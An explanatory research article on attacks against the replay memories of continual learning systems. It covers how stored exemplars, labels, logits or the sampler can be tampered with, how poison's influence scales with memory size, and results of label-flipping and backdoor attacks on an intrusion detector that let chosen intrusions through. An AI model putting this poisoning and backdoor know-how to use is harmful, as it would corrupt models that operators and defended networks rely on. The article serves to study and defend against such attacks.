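# Tampering with the Replay Memory of Continual Learning Systems

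## What is a replay memory, and why does a continual learner depend on it?

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. For example, an image classifier might learn ten animals this month and ten vehicles the next, or a network intrusion detector might learn each new family of attack as it appears. The alternative is to retrain from scratch on all the data collected so far. Companies tend to do this despite the expense, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024).

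When neural networks train on something new, they lose much of what they could do before, often within a few updates. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Perhaps the most common remedy is a replay memory, or replay buffer, which is a small store of examples from past tasks that the training program mixes into later training. Each stored example, with its label, is called an exemplar. *FOREVER* (2026) describes replay as widely adopted for language models too.

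A replay memory uses a few hundred or a few thousand items to represent all past data. Anyone who can alter those items, or choose which of them the learner sees, has some control over what the model retains. Research on this kind of tampering is still new. In August 2026, *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) stated that nobody in its field had yet examined the memory as a target.

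### Forgetting, with two tasks

A network might first learn to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and then twos from threes. At each training step, the program shows the network a batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse) and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. During the second task, each batch holds only twos and threes, so the loss does not rise when the network starts to misread zeros, and training does not correct the parameter changes that ruin that skill. If all four digits share one output layer, training damages the skill more directly, because the right answer is never "zero" or "one" and each step lowers those two outputs.

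Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both tasks when their examples arrive shuffled together, so the network is large enough for both. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed drastic forgetting after only a little new training.

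An intrusion detector built by Ariffin and colleagues shows how complete the loss can be. It learned eight classes of network traffic, one benign and seven hostile, two at a time. When the model was trained on each pair in turn without replay, its final accuracy over all eight classes was 0.0052. The last pair makes up 0.52% of the test set (1,181 of 227,723 records), and the model was assigning practically everything to those two classes. With a replay memory holding 1% of each class's traffic, accuracy was 0.9949, and with 10% it was 0.9994, compared with 0.9997 for a model trained on all the data at once. These figures come from a single dataset and a single random seed, but the gap between training with and without replay is far too wide to be due to chance.

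### One training step with replay

Replay imitates shuffled training by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new batch + loss on a batch from memory

Some methods weight the second term. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version, and a single step of it runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch from the current task (ten examples in their experiments).
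2. Draw a batch of the same size at random from the memory.
3. Stack the two batches, compute the loss on all twenty examples and adjust the parameters once.
4. Update the memory: decide which of the new examples to keep, and which exemplars they displace.

The adjustment in step 3 follows the average of two gradients, one from the new task and one from the old ones. The memory batch stays at ten examples whatever the size of the memory, so the old tasks together carry as much weight as the new one in every update, even when only a handful of stored examples represent them. Ariffin and colleagues instead combine the memory and the new data into one pool and draw batches from that, so a smaller memory also makes up a smaller share of the training. This difference strongly affects how much influence one bad exemplar can have.

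Chaudhry and colleagues found that replaying a single stored example per class raised average accuracy by between 7% and 17% on their four benchmarks. This is a little surprising, since a network that sees the same few examples hundreds of times ought to memorise them and learn nothing general. They attribute the result to training on the later tasks, which keeps the network from fitting the stored examples too closely. It also seems to take less data to keep a skill than to acquire it.

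### How the memory fills

A fixed-size memory needs a rule for which examples to store. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) names reservoir sampling as a typical choice. This rule keeps a uniform random sample of a stream even when the stream's length is unknown. The first *m* examples fill the *m* slots. After that, the *n*th example enters with probability *m*/*n* and overwrites a random slot. Each stored example survives that step with probability 1 − 1/*n*. Multiplying an example's probability of entering by its probabilities of surviving each later step gives *m*/*n*, so every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the memory.

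Suppose the memory has 200 slots and the stream is CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. In a single pass, the last image has a 0.4% chance of being stored, and the memory ends up with about 20 images per class. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) tested a much larger stream, 900 million frames of experience from a series of tasks, and found little difference between memories of 450 million and 50 million frames. With a memory of 5 million, the learner forgot slightly more.

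Because reservoir sampling keeps a representative sample of the stream, a few classes that dominate the stream will also dominate the memory, which *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) calls the Achilles heel of the method. When the memory is tiny, reservoir sampling can also remove every example of a class by chance. Chaudhry and colleagues saw this happen to some early classes as tasks accumulated. Reservoir sampling was still the best rule they tried, except with fewer than three exemplars per class.

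Class-balanced sampling deals with both problems. In the version that *VERSE* (2023) describes, a new example replaces one from whichever class has the most exemplars in memory. Ariffin and colleagues use the term "class-balanced" more loosely. Their memory keeps a fixed percentage of each class, so benign traffic, about 77% of their data, is still by far the largest class in memory.

Herding is an older technique for choosing representative samples without randomness. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) uses it in a method of the same name for learning new classes over time. The network turns each image of a class into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the program averages these vectors to get the class mean. It then picks exemplars one by one, each time taking the image that brings the average of the chosen set closest to the class mean. With one-dimensional features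 of 2, 3, 5 and 10, the mean is 5. The first pick is 5. The second is 3, because 3 and 5 average 4, which is closer to the mean than 5 paired with 2 or 10. Herding can also pick an outlier if it brings the average closer to the mean. The third pick here is 10, which gives an average of 6, whereas 2 would give 3.3.

If the memory can hold *K* exemplars and the learner has met *t* classes, each class gets *K*/*t* of them. With 2,000 slots, that is 200 exemplars per class for ten classes and 20 per class for a hundred. When new classes arrive, the program removes images from the end of each old class's list, so the images it picked first stay longest. Someone who knows the features can therefore predict which images will remain, whereas with a reservoir they would also need to know the random numbers.

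### Four methods, and other things to store

Most of the experiments on tampering use one or more of these methods:

- **ER** (Experience Replay) is the training step above, with the same loss on new and replayed examples.
- **ER-ACE** computes the loss on new data over the classes in the incoming batch only, and lets old classes enter through the replayed batch.
- **DER++** (from Dark Experience Replay) stores the model's earlier outputs beside each exemplar's label, and penalises the current model for departing from either.
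- **iCaRL** combines herding with a penalty for changed outputs on old classes, and classifies a new image by the nearest class average of stored exemplars.

ER-ACE corrects a fault in ER. When a new class first appears, its examples land among the clusters that the network has formed for old classes, and training with the ordinary loss pushes the old clusters aside. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, prevented this by leaving old classes out of the loss on new data, and reported an average relative gain of 36% in accuracy over ER. The network therefore learns to tell new classes from old ones only from replayed examples.

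DER++ also stores each example's logits, the raw scores a network produces before it converts them into probabilities. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, save the logits when the example enters the memory. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) gives the loss, with its usual weights, as the ordinary loss on new data, plus half the squared difference between current and stored logits, plus half the ordinary loss on the stored labels. Someone could therefore corrupt the input, the label or the logits of any exemplar. In iCaRL, the averages of the exemplars also decide every prediction, so changing the exemplars can alter the model's answers before any further training.

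(The abbreviation DER has a second meaning. In Kluss and Bunzel (2026), *Catastrophic Learning*, it stands for Dynamically Expandable Representation, an unrelated method that adds a new feature extractor at each stage.)

Learners can store other kinds of summary besides examples. Some keep importance scores, which measure how much earlier tasks depend on each parameter, and penalise changes to the parameters that score high. Learners that work on graphs, such as citation networks, may keep selected nodes or subgraphs. Others train a generator that imitates the old data and replay its output. A learner can also replay data without storing anything extra. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small language model learned four tasks on three-digit numbers in turn, and replaying its own generated text removed the forgetting entirely. The memory that a language-model agent reads at run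 time is different, because its contents go into the prompt and do not change the model's parameters.

### Measuring what a learner keeps

Experiments use two main test settings, and the choice between them greatly affects the results. In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task each test input belongs to. In class-incremental learning, it isn't told and must choose among all classes seen so far. van de Ven and colleagues describe a network that learns pianos and guitars first, then saxophones and violins. In the task-incremental setting it only has to separate piano from guitar, or saxophone from violin, while in the class-incremental setting it has to choose among all four. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), which set out these definitions, ranks the task-incremental setting as the easiest, since one could even train a separate network for each task and forget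 nothing.

The usual scores all come from one table, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced. After each task the experimenter tests the model on every task. Here is an invented case with three tasks, in percent:

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 90 | – | – |
| After learning task 2 | 93 | 94 | – |
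| After learning task 3 | 60 | 76 | 95 |

Final accuracy is the average of the last row: (60 + 76 + 95) / 3 = 77%.

Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal, which holds the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it. Negative values mean forgetting. Accuracy fell from 90 to 60 on task 1 and from 94 to 76 on task 2, so backward transfer is (−30 − 18) / 2 = −24 points.

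The forgetting score is the average drop from the best accuracy the model had on each task before the end. Task 1 peaked at 93, so the score is (33 + 18) / 2 = 25.5 points. The two scores are usually close but not interchangeable, and sign conventions vary between papers. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) reports backward transfer with its sign reversed, so a larger number means more forgetting.

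Final accuracy alone can mislead. A model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that learned the first and nothing after it. Backward transfer can also mislead, because if an attack stops the model from learning a task, the model has nothing to forget and the score can look excellent. Kluss and Bunzel study attacks of this kind.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned data, and its trigger is the input pattern that activates it. For backdoor attacks, researchers also measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the label the attacker wanted. If 1,000 hostile connections carry the trigger and the detector labels 970 of them benign, the rate is 97%. This means little by itself, since a detector that labels everything benign would score 100%. Interpreting it also requires the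 accuracy on clean inputs and, preferably, the error rate on the same hostile inputs without the trigger.

With these scores one can see how heavily a learner leans on its memory. Buzzega and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and varied the number of exemplars. Final accuracy, in percent, came out as follows:

| Exemplars stored | ER, class-incremental | DER++, class-incremental | iCaRL, class-incremental | ER, task-incremental |
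|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 61.0 |
| 200 | 44.8 | 64.9 | 49.0 | 91.2 |
| 500 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 47.6 | 93.6 |
| 5,120 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 55.1 | 97.0 |
| All data at once | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 98.3 |

The 19.6% accuracy in the first row reflects the same collapse as the intrusion detector's, with the model recognizing only the last two of ten classes. Storing 200 images, 0.4% of the training set, more than doubles that accuracy for ER and more than triples it for DER++. But ER still forgets a great deal with 200 exemplars. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured its forgetting at 60 points in the class-incremental setting, compared with 5 points in the task-incremental setting with the same memory size.

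A class-incremental learner therefore performs poorly even before an attack. In the experiments of Sharshar and colleagues, ER with 500 exemplars reached 50.4% on this benchmark without an attacker, and its backward transfer was −55.1 points. Any damage from an attack has to be measured against a baseline like this.

### What an attacker can reach

Attack papers differ widely in how much power they give the attacker, so their results are hard to compare without sorting them by the attacker's level of access. Nearly all of the papers fall into four such levels.

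| Access | What the attacker can change | A possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying training data | New examples or their labels, before the learner sees them | Poisoned material in a public data source |
| Writing to the memory | Exemplars and labels already in store | A break-in at the exemplar store or the labelling pipeline |
| Controlling the sampler | Which exemplars the learner replays at each step | A compromised selection service or tampered random seeds |
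| Controlling training itself | Anything, including the loss and the parameters | Training outsourced to a dishonest contractor |

Supplying data is probably the easiest of these to arrange, because developers often gather examples from sources they do not control. But this attacker affects the memory only if the admission rule happens to keep a poisoned example. Writing to the memory directly removes that dependence on chance. Ariffin and colleagues give their attacker write access to the stored exemplars but no access to the model's parameters or gradients.

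The sampler chooses which exemplars to replay, and an attacker who controls it can do harm with entirely genuine data. In the set-up of Sharshar and colleagues, this attacker can read the labels and some logged scores, such as the model's past loss on each exemplar, but cannot edit an image, a label or a parameter. The levels of access are therefore not strictly nested, since someone who runs the sampler may be unable to write to the memory, and someone who can write to the memory may be unable to run the sampler. Only control of training includes all the other levels. An attacker with that much power hardly needs the memory, so experiments at that level are weak evidence about the memory in particular.

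Besides access, an attacker may need knowledge of the system. Kluss and Bunzel test attacks that swap labels or images between tasks, which require no knowledge of the learning method. They also test attacks that compute precise alterations to the data. For these, the attacker must have the model, or a good copy of it, and must know which continual learning method the victim uses.

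## Does a small memory make each stored example more dangerous?

Five altered exemplars are 1% of a memory of 500, whereas five altered images are 0.01% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A small memory does make each altered exemplar more dangerous, but how much more depends on how the learner mixes old and new examples. Replay adds to the danger because the learner trains on the same exemplars again and again and usually no longer has the original data to check them against.

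### One exemplar, followed through training

Suppose a learner is trained on CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each. Each class has 5,000 training images, so each task has 10,000. The memory has 500 slots, shared equally among the classes seen so far. The learner trains on each task for 10 epochs in batches of 64 new images, and adds 50 exemplars drawn at random from memory to every batch.

At the end of training, the memory holds 50 images of each class. Each image is then 2% of what remains of its class, up from 0.02% of the original 5,000, so a single altered label makes up a hundred times as much of the evidence. This share rises gradually and is 0.4% after the first task, when the memory holds 250 images from each of only two classes.

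Repetition adds to this. An epoch takes 157 batches (10,000 divided by 64, rounded up), so a task of 10 epochs takes 1,570 steps. At each step an exemplar has a one-in-ten chance of being in the batch, so the learner replays it about 157 times during every later task, compared with only 10 times during the task it came from.

An image from the first task would be replayed about 628 times if it stayed in memory to the end. Most do not stay, because the program removes four in five first-task images to make room for later classes. If it removes them at random, an altered image has a 20% chance of staying to the end. If it uses herding, which keeps the earliest picks, an attacker who altered one of those picks could expect it to be replayed all 628 or so times.

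The number of times each exemplar is replayed varies widely across published settings. In the benchmark runs of *Drift and Dependence* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the learner stores 2,000 exemplars, replays 64 per step and trains for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of 5,000 images, it sees each exemplar 20 times during the exemplar's own task and replays it 50 times during each later task. Chaudhry and colleagues pass through the data only once. In one of their experiments, the memory has 85 slots, about one per class, and the learner replays ten exemplars per step. It sees each exemplar once during the exemplar's own task and, once the memory is nearly full, replays it about 30 times per task.

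### How the replay rule changes the answer

The calculation above assumes that the learner replays a fixed number of exemplars per step. Some learners instead replay a fixed fraction of the memory, as in the experiments of Sharshar and colleagues. Others pool the memory with the new data, as in the work of Ariffin and colleagues and in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (Hess, Jha and colleagues, 2026). When the data are pooled, the memory's share of training is its size divided by the size of the whole pool.

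Here is the worked example again under each rule, for three memory sizes. The last three columns show how many times the learner trains on one exemplar during a later task.

| Exemplars stored | One exemplar's share of its class's memory at the end | 50 replayed per step | 10% of the memory replayed per step | Pooled with new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 1,570 | 157 | 10 |
| 500 | 2% | 157 | 157 | 10 |
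| 5,000 | 0.2% | 16 | 157 | 10 |

A small memory clearly makes each stored example more dangerous when the learner replays a fixed number of exemplars, because cutting the memory to a tenth gives each one ten times as many replays. If the learner instead pools the exemplars with the new images, each exemplar counts exactly as much as a new image, whatever the size of the memory. The memory's share of the training data then falls as it shrinks, so an attacker who rewrote the whole memory would control 33% of the data at 5,000 exemplars, 4.8% at 500 and 0.5% at 50.

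That half percent may still be all the learner has on its old classes. The second column of the table is the same under every rule. When one of 50 stored exemplars is altered, only four clean images of its class remain. Pooling limits how much an altered exemplar can influence the model, but it adds no clean examples to offset that influence.

If the learner replays a fixed fraction of its memory, the number of replays per exemplar stays the same, but the replayed batch grows with the memory. Alongside 64 new images, the learner would replay 5, 50 or 500 old ones, which is 7%, 44% or 89% of the combined batch. A larger memory therefore gives whoever controls replay a larger share of each update. This may help explain why the sampler attack of Sharshar and colleagues grew stronger with larger memories.

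### How far one training example can move a model

Statisticians have a standard tool for this question, the influence function, which estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. For a model trained on *n* examples, replacing an example *z* with an altered version *z′* changes the parameters by approximately

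−(1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on *z′* − gradient of the loss on *z*)

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data resist a move in each direction. The factor 1/*n* formalizes the intuition about size. Other things being equal, one example among 500 moves the model a hundred times as far as one among 50,000.

Examples the model handles badly also have more influence. Koh and Liang show this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, where outliers can dominate the fitted parameters. A mislabeled image is usually an outlier in this sense, at least until the model has learned it.

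The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, which is not true of neural networks. Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of removing an example and retraining. The estimates matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits and remained informative for a convolutional network. They are less reliable when many examples change together. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that the parameters may then move a long way, which can make the approximation loose. Multiplying the effect of one altered exemplar by ten would therefore be the wrong way to estimate the damage from ten.

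Neither work deals with replay. The obvious extension is to replace 1/*n* with an exemplar's weight in the replay loss. In the loss used by Gong and colleagues, every old task counts as much as the new one, so each exemplar has a weight of 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of exemplars per old task, and each new example has a weight of 1/*n*. During the fifth task of the worked example, *m* is 125 and *n* is 10,000, so one exemplar weighs as much as 80 new images. With batches of 50 old and 64 new images, the old tasks together get slightly less weight than the new one, and the ratio falls to about 16, because each exemplar is replayed 157 times while each new image is seen 10 times.

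However, the 157 replays don't all affect the model equally. *Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) analyzes the gradient of the usual classification loss, which depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Once the model fits an exemplar well, that difference is close to zero and the exemplar hardly changes the parameters. The early replays of an altered exemplar probably teach the model the wrong answer, and the later ones mostly keep training on the new task from erasing that answer.

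### How much poison a dataset can tolerate

Influence functions describe small changes to a particular model. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how many altered examples would defeat any learner. They conjecture that if the most efficient possible learner needs *n* clean examples to classify a certain input correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, up to a constant factor. They assume the adversary knows the true distribution of the data and can both insert and remove examples.

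This is roughly because any *n* examples drawn from such a dataset would be expected to include a poisoned one. More exactly, if two possible versions of the truth produce data that differ by 1% in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), a learner needs on the order of 100 clean examples to tell which version is true. But an adversary who alters 1% of the dataset on average can make data from one version look exactly like data from the other. The fraction the adversary must alter is therefore inversely related to the number of clean examples the learner needs.

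Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few simplified problems, but it remains unproven for real image data. In one problem, a perfect feature extractor has already sorted the inputs into *k* clusters, one per class, and the learner only has to match clusters with labels. It needs on the order of *k* examples, and altering about 1/*k* of the dataset defeats any defence. In another, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner can only memorise them. The proofs also cover classes that form round Gaussian clouds.

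Suppose, for illustration, that a skill takes 100 clean examples to learn. Under the conjecture, the 10,000 original images of a task could then tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned ones, and a replay memory of 500 could tolerate on the order of 5. Both are 1%, so the conjecture gives no reason to think that a small memory tolerates a smaller percentage of poison than a large one.

Whether the number or the percentage matters depends on how the attacker gets in:

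- Someone who has broken into the exemplar store can perhaps alter 5% of it as easily as 1%, so a larger memory would offer little protection.
- Someone who has to alter exemplars one at a time, with some risk of discovery each time, gains a lot from a small memory.
- Someone who poisons 1% of the incoming data will end up with about 1% of a reservoir, whatever its size. In a small memory, chance plays a larger part. A reservoir of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no poisoned example, but a 9% chance of containing two or more, which is at least 4% of the memory.

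The conjecture applies most directly to learners that train only on the memory, such as GDumb, a baseline that Verwimp and colleagues discuss. GDumb fills a class-balanced memory during the stream and then trains a model on it from scratch. Ordinary replay starts from a model that has already learned the old task from its full data. Keeping a skill seems to take fewer examples than acquiring it, so a replay learner may tolerate more poison than the conjecture would suggest, though nobody appears to have proved this.

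The conjecture also applies to only one test input at a time. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), it may overestimate attacks on overall accuracy, since the poison that changes one prediction may not change another. It is more reliable for attacks that target particular inputs.

### Whether an attacker can skew a random sample

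An attacker who only supplies data to a reservoir depends on chance, but one who can also see the memory's contents can adapt what they send next. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study the second case as a game. In each round the adversary submits an item, the sampler keeps or discards it at random, and the adversary sees the updated sample.

The paper first shows how an adversary can make the sample badly unrepresentative. Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the sampler keeps each one with some fixed probability. The adversary sends 0.5, then 0.75 if the sampler kept it or 0.25 if not. The adversary continues halving the remaining range, so every new number is larger than all those kept so far and smaller than all those discarded. At the end, the sample consists of the smallest numbers in the stream, and its median is far from the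 true median. The same strategy works almost as well against a reservoir.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev regard this attack as theoretical, because every halving requires another binary digit of precision. Their main result is a guarantee. Let *R* be a list of properties whose frequency in the sample should match their frequency in the stream. A reservoir of size *k* gets all of them right to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

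*k* ≥ 2 × (ln|*R*| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

where |*R*| is the number of properties on the list. This holds against any adversary, even one with unlimited computing power. For a stream fixed in advance, a similar formula holds with the VC dimension of the list in place of ln|*R*|. (The VC dimension is a measure of complexity that can be much smaller.) They also prove that the extra cost is partly unavoidable. Keeping the sample representative at every moment, which matters for replay because the learner uses the memory throughout the stream, takes only slightly more space.

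If the list contains only the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 99% certainty is enough, the formula requires 1,521 slots to keep each class's share of the memory within 10 percentage points of its share of the full dataset. With 500 slots, the guaranteed margin is about 17 points. Each class is only 10% of the full dataset, so this guarantee would not rule out a class disappearing from memory. The formula is a sufficient condition, and a 500-slot reservoir may do much better in practice. Still, typical replay memories are too small for the formula to guarantee much, and halving the margin takes four times as many slots.

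This result has limits when applied to replay. A short list of properties, such as class shares, leaves out most of what a network can learn from images, and a list of every pattern it could learn would be enormous. More fundamentally, the theorem guarantees only that the memory resembles the stream, which may be poisoned. If 5% of the incoming data are poisoned, a perfectly representative memory is 5% poisoned too. The guarantee also does not cover herding or class-balanced selection, which follow different rules.

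### What small memories do without an attacker

Experiments on untampered memories give some idea of how closely a learner follows its stored examples. In 2017 Lopez-Paz and Ranzato considered it obvious that a learner would overfit a small memory, memorising it and learning nothing general. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in 2019 on rotated handwritten digits, keeping ten images from the first task, one per digit. When the learner then trained on those ten alone, its accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 40%.

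Training on the ten images together with the second task worked better than training on the second task alone, even though the model fitted the ten images almost perfectly. The benefit depended on how closely the tasks were related. When the rotation made the tasks conflict, so that an upside-down 2 could look like a 5, accuracy on the first task was 30%, lower than with the memory alone.

In their experiments on CIFAR-100 in the easier task-incremental setting, accuracy rose quickly with memory size. With reservoir sampling, it went from 53.1% with one exemplar per class to 68.5% with thirteen, about the same as a model trained on all tasks at once.

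Verwimp and colleagues disputed the more optimistic reading after mapping the loss around a network trained in the class-incremental setting. Replay kept the model inside the region of parameters where the first task's loss was low, which explains why it works. But it also drew the model to the edge of that region, where the loss on the stored examples poorly reflects the loss on the whole task. On miniImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the loss on the stored examples was zero while the loss on the first task's test images had risen considerably.

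To test this explanation, they added a few training steps on the memory alone after each task, to move the model back from the edge. Final accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

| Dataset | 100 exemplars, without and with extra steps | 1,000 exemplars, without and with extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 72.9 → 82.3 | 90.2 → 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.7 → 47.4 | 70.7 → 70.8 |
| miniImageNet | 25.7 → 29.8 | 46.6 → 47.4 |

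The gains are larger for the smaller memory, as their explanation predicts. But on CIFAR-10 the differences are within the variation between runs, so the harm from overfitting seems to depend heavily on the dataset. The remedy would also be risky with a tampered memory, because it trains the model on the exemplars with no new data to dilute them.

The two teams agree that the network memorises its exemplars. This is probably the most important finding for tampering, because a network that fits every stored example almost perfectly will presumably fit the altered ones too. It is still uncertain how far the error spreads to other images of the class.

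Mi and colleagues found a different drawback of small memories. They used adversarial training, which trains a model on images perturbed to fool it, to help it resist such perturbations later. In the class-incremental setting, ER correctly classified 17.9% of perturbed test images with 200 exemplars and 27.3% with 5,120. A model trained on all the data at once reached 50.9%. They attribute part of this gap to the small number of old examples, which leaves the boundary between old and new classes poorly defined and biases the gradients. Their attacks change test images, not the memory, so the result is only indirectly relevant to tampering.

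These experiments date from 2019 to 2023. Newer work supports the general picture and makes it more exact. Gong and colleagues derive an effective sample size for replay:

effective sample size = 1 / ((*T* − 1)/*m* + 1/*n*)

for *T* tasks, with *m* exemplars per old task and *n* new examples. One part of the gap between training loss and true loss shrinks with the square root of this number. In the fifth task of the worked example it is about 31, despite the 10,000 new images, and an unlimited supply of new images would leave it at 31. Doubling the memory would raise it to 62. In a controlled test with a simple linear learner, the gap shrank in proportion to *m* to the power −0.44, close to the −0.5 that the theory predicts.

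A larger memory also has drawbacks. *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (2026) shows, in a theoretical model, that more replay makes the learner worse at adapting to new tasks and can reduce the error on old tasks only up to a limit.

Exemplars may also affect more than the tasks they come from. Hess and colleagues split image datasets into four similar chunks and compared a model trained jointly on all the chunks so far with an ensemble that forgot nothing because it kept a copy of the network after every chunk. The jointly trained model still learned better features. They conclude that training on data together has a benefit beyond preventing forgetting, and suggest that replay recovers some of that benefit. If they are right, a corrupted memory could harm what the model learns from new data as well as what it retains from old data.

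### Size, repetition and missing originals

A small memory usually means frequent replay, so the effects of size and repetition are hard to separate. *Learning to Continually Learn Rapidly from Few and Noisy Data* (2021) attributes overfitting to this link, because a learner with fewer stored examples draws the same ones more often. But repetition can cause trouble without any change in size. Gong and colleagues held the memory at 160 exemplars per task and raised the number of tasks from 2 to 16. The average gap between training loss and true loss rose from 0.0045 to 0.0156, although the term for memory size, averaged the same way, predicted a fall. They attribute the rise to a mismatch between the stored examples and the old tasks, and to a dependence on those examples that builds up from task to task.

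If a tampering experiment varies the number of exemplars but replays a fixed number per step, it also changes how often each exemplar is replayed. The same applies to tests that flip stored labels at several memory sizes. To isolate the effect of size, the experimenter would have to keep replays per exemplar constant, for instance by replaying a fixed fraction of the memory at each step, and adjust the loss so that the old tasks keep the same total weight.

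While the learner trains on an exemplar's own task, 4,999 other images of the same class counteract one wrong label, but later only 49 do. Losing the original data is a separate problem, because the operator can no longer compare a suspicious exemplar with its source or use the originals to retrain the model after discovering an attack. Without them, a changed label looks much like any other. A memory of 5,000 has the same problem as a memory of 50, although its clean exemplars give a detector more to compare a suspicious one with. A company that keeps its old data and uses replay only to save computing time avoids this problem, however small its memory.

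## What happens when stored examples or labels are altered?

The most direct way to tamper with a replay memory is to overwrite its entries. Ariffin and colleagues tested this most fully, running two attacks on the same intrusion detector's memory. One destroyed the detector's overall accuracy, which any operator tracking it would notice. The other let chosen intrusions through while overall accuracy stayed high.

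### The detector and its training

The data come from CICIDS2017, a public benchmark of labelled network traffic. Each record describes a flow, or one connection between two machines, using 78 features such as packet counts and the gaps between packets. The detector learned its eight classes in four stages, keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of each earlier class in memory. The last column, calculated from the class counts, shows how much of each stage's training pool came from memory.

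| Stage | Classes | New training flows | Test flows | Memory's share of the pool, at 1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign, DoS GoldenEye | 529,439 | 176,480 | none |
| 2 | DoS Hulk, DoS Slowhttptest | 141,943 | 47,315 | 4%, 27% |
| 3 | DoS slowloris, FTP-Patator | 8,240 | 2,747 | 45%, 89% |
| 4 | Heartbleed, SSH-Patator | 3,545 | 1,181 | 66%, 95% |

The DoS classes are attempts to overwhelm a server, the Patator classes are attempts to guess passwords, and Heartbleed exploits a flaw in encryption software. The last stage is so small that even the 1% memory is larger than the new data.

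### Every stored label wrong

In the first attack, the attacker changes every stored label after each stage. Each exemplar keeps its features but gets the label of another class, drawn at random from those in memory. The paper's "poison rate" of 1%, 5% or 10% is therefore the size of the memory, and the share of stored labels that are false is always 100%.

The replay term of the loss now measures how far the model's predictions are from these false labels. By the last stage, the memory holds six classes. If each flip starts from the true label, a stored benign flow always carries one of the five attack labels, each equally likely. Training lowers the replay term by moving probability away from the correct label, so a model that learned this memory perfectly would get every old class wrong.

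The table shows the results for both attacks. A class's F1 score is high only if the model finds most of that class's flows (recall) and is usually right when it assigns a flow to the class (precision). Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, with each class weighted equally, however rare it is.

| Memory size | Clean: accuracy, macro-F1 | Labels flipped: accuracy, macro-F1 | Backdoor: accuracy, macro-F1 |
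|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.0052, 0.0014 | – | – |
| 1% | 0.9949, 0.9352 | 0.0053, 0.2074 | 0.9992, 0.9679 |
| 5% | 0.9987, 0.9283 | 0.0052, 0.2244 | 0.9982, 0.9047 |
| 10% | 0.9994, 0.9953 | 0.0052, 0.2077 | 0.9776, 0.8933 |

Ariffin and colleagues compare all the attacked runs with a single clean run, which had an accuracy of 0.9995 and a macro-F1 of 0.9957. When the labels were flipped, the detector lost nearly all its accuracy at every memory size.

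### What the flipped model had learned

Judging by the reported scores, the model in this collapse seems to have learned the two newest classes well and forgotten the other six. The paper's explanation, that the model "can no longer fit even the current experience" and assigns almost everything to a single class, is therefore probably wrong.

Accuracy after flipping almost exactly matches the newest classes' 0.52% share of the test flows, as it did when the detector had no memory. But macro-F1 shows that the models fail in different ways. The model without a memory scored 0.0014, close to the roughly 0.0013 that a model would score if it labelled every flow SSH-Patator and was right only 0.5% of the time. The flipped models scored between 0.21 and 0.22, nearer to the 0.25 (2/8) that a model would score if it recognised both newest classes perfectly and confused all the old ones with each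 other.

The forgetting score is consistent with this, at about 0.999 for every memory size. A drop that large can happen only if the model was once almost perfect on those stages, and it learned two of them alongside a fully flipped memory.

The misreading seems to come from how the paper measures intransigence, or failure to learn new material. Ariffin and colleagues calculate it as the gap in overall accuracy between the continual learner and a model trained on all the data at once. Forgetting six classes therefore produces a large gap even if the learner has no trouble with new data.

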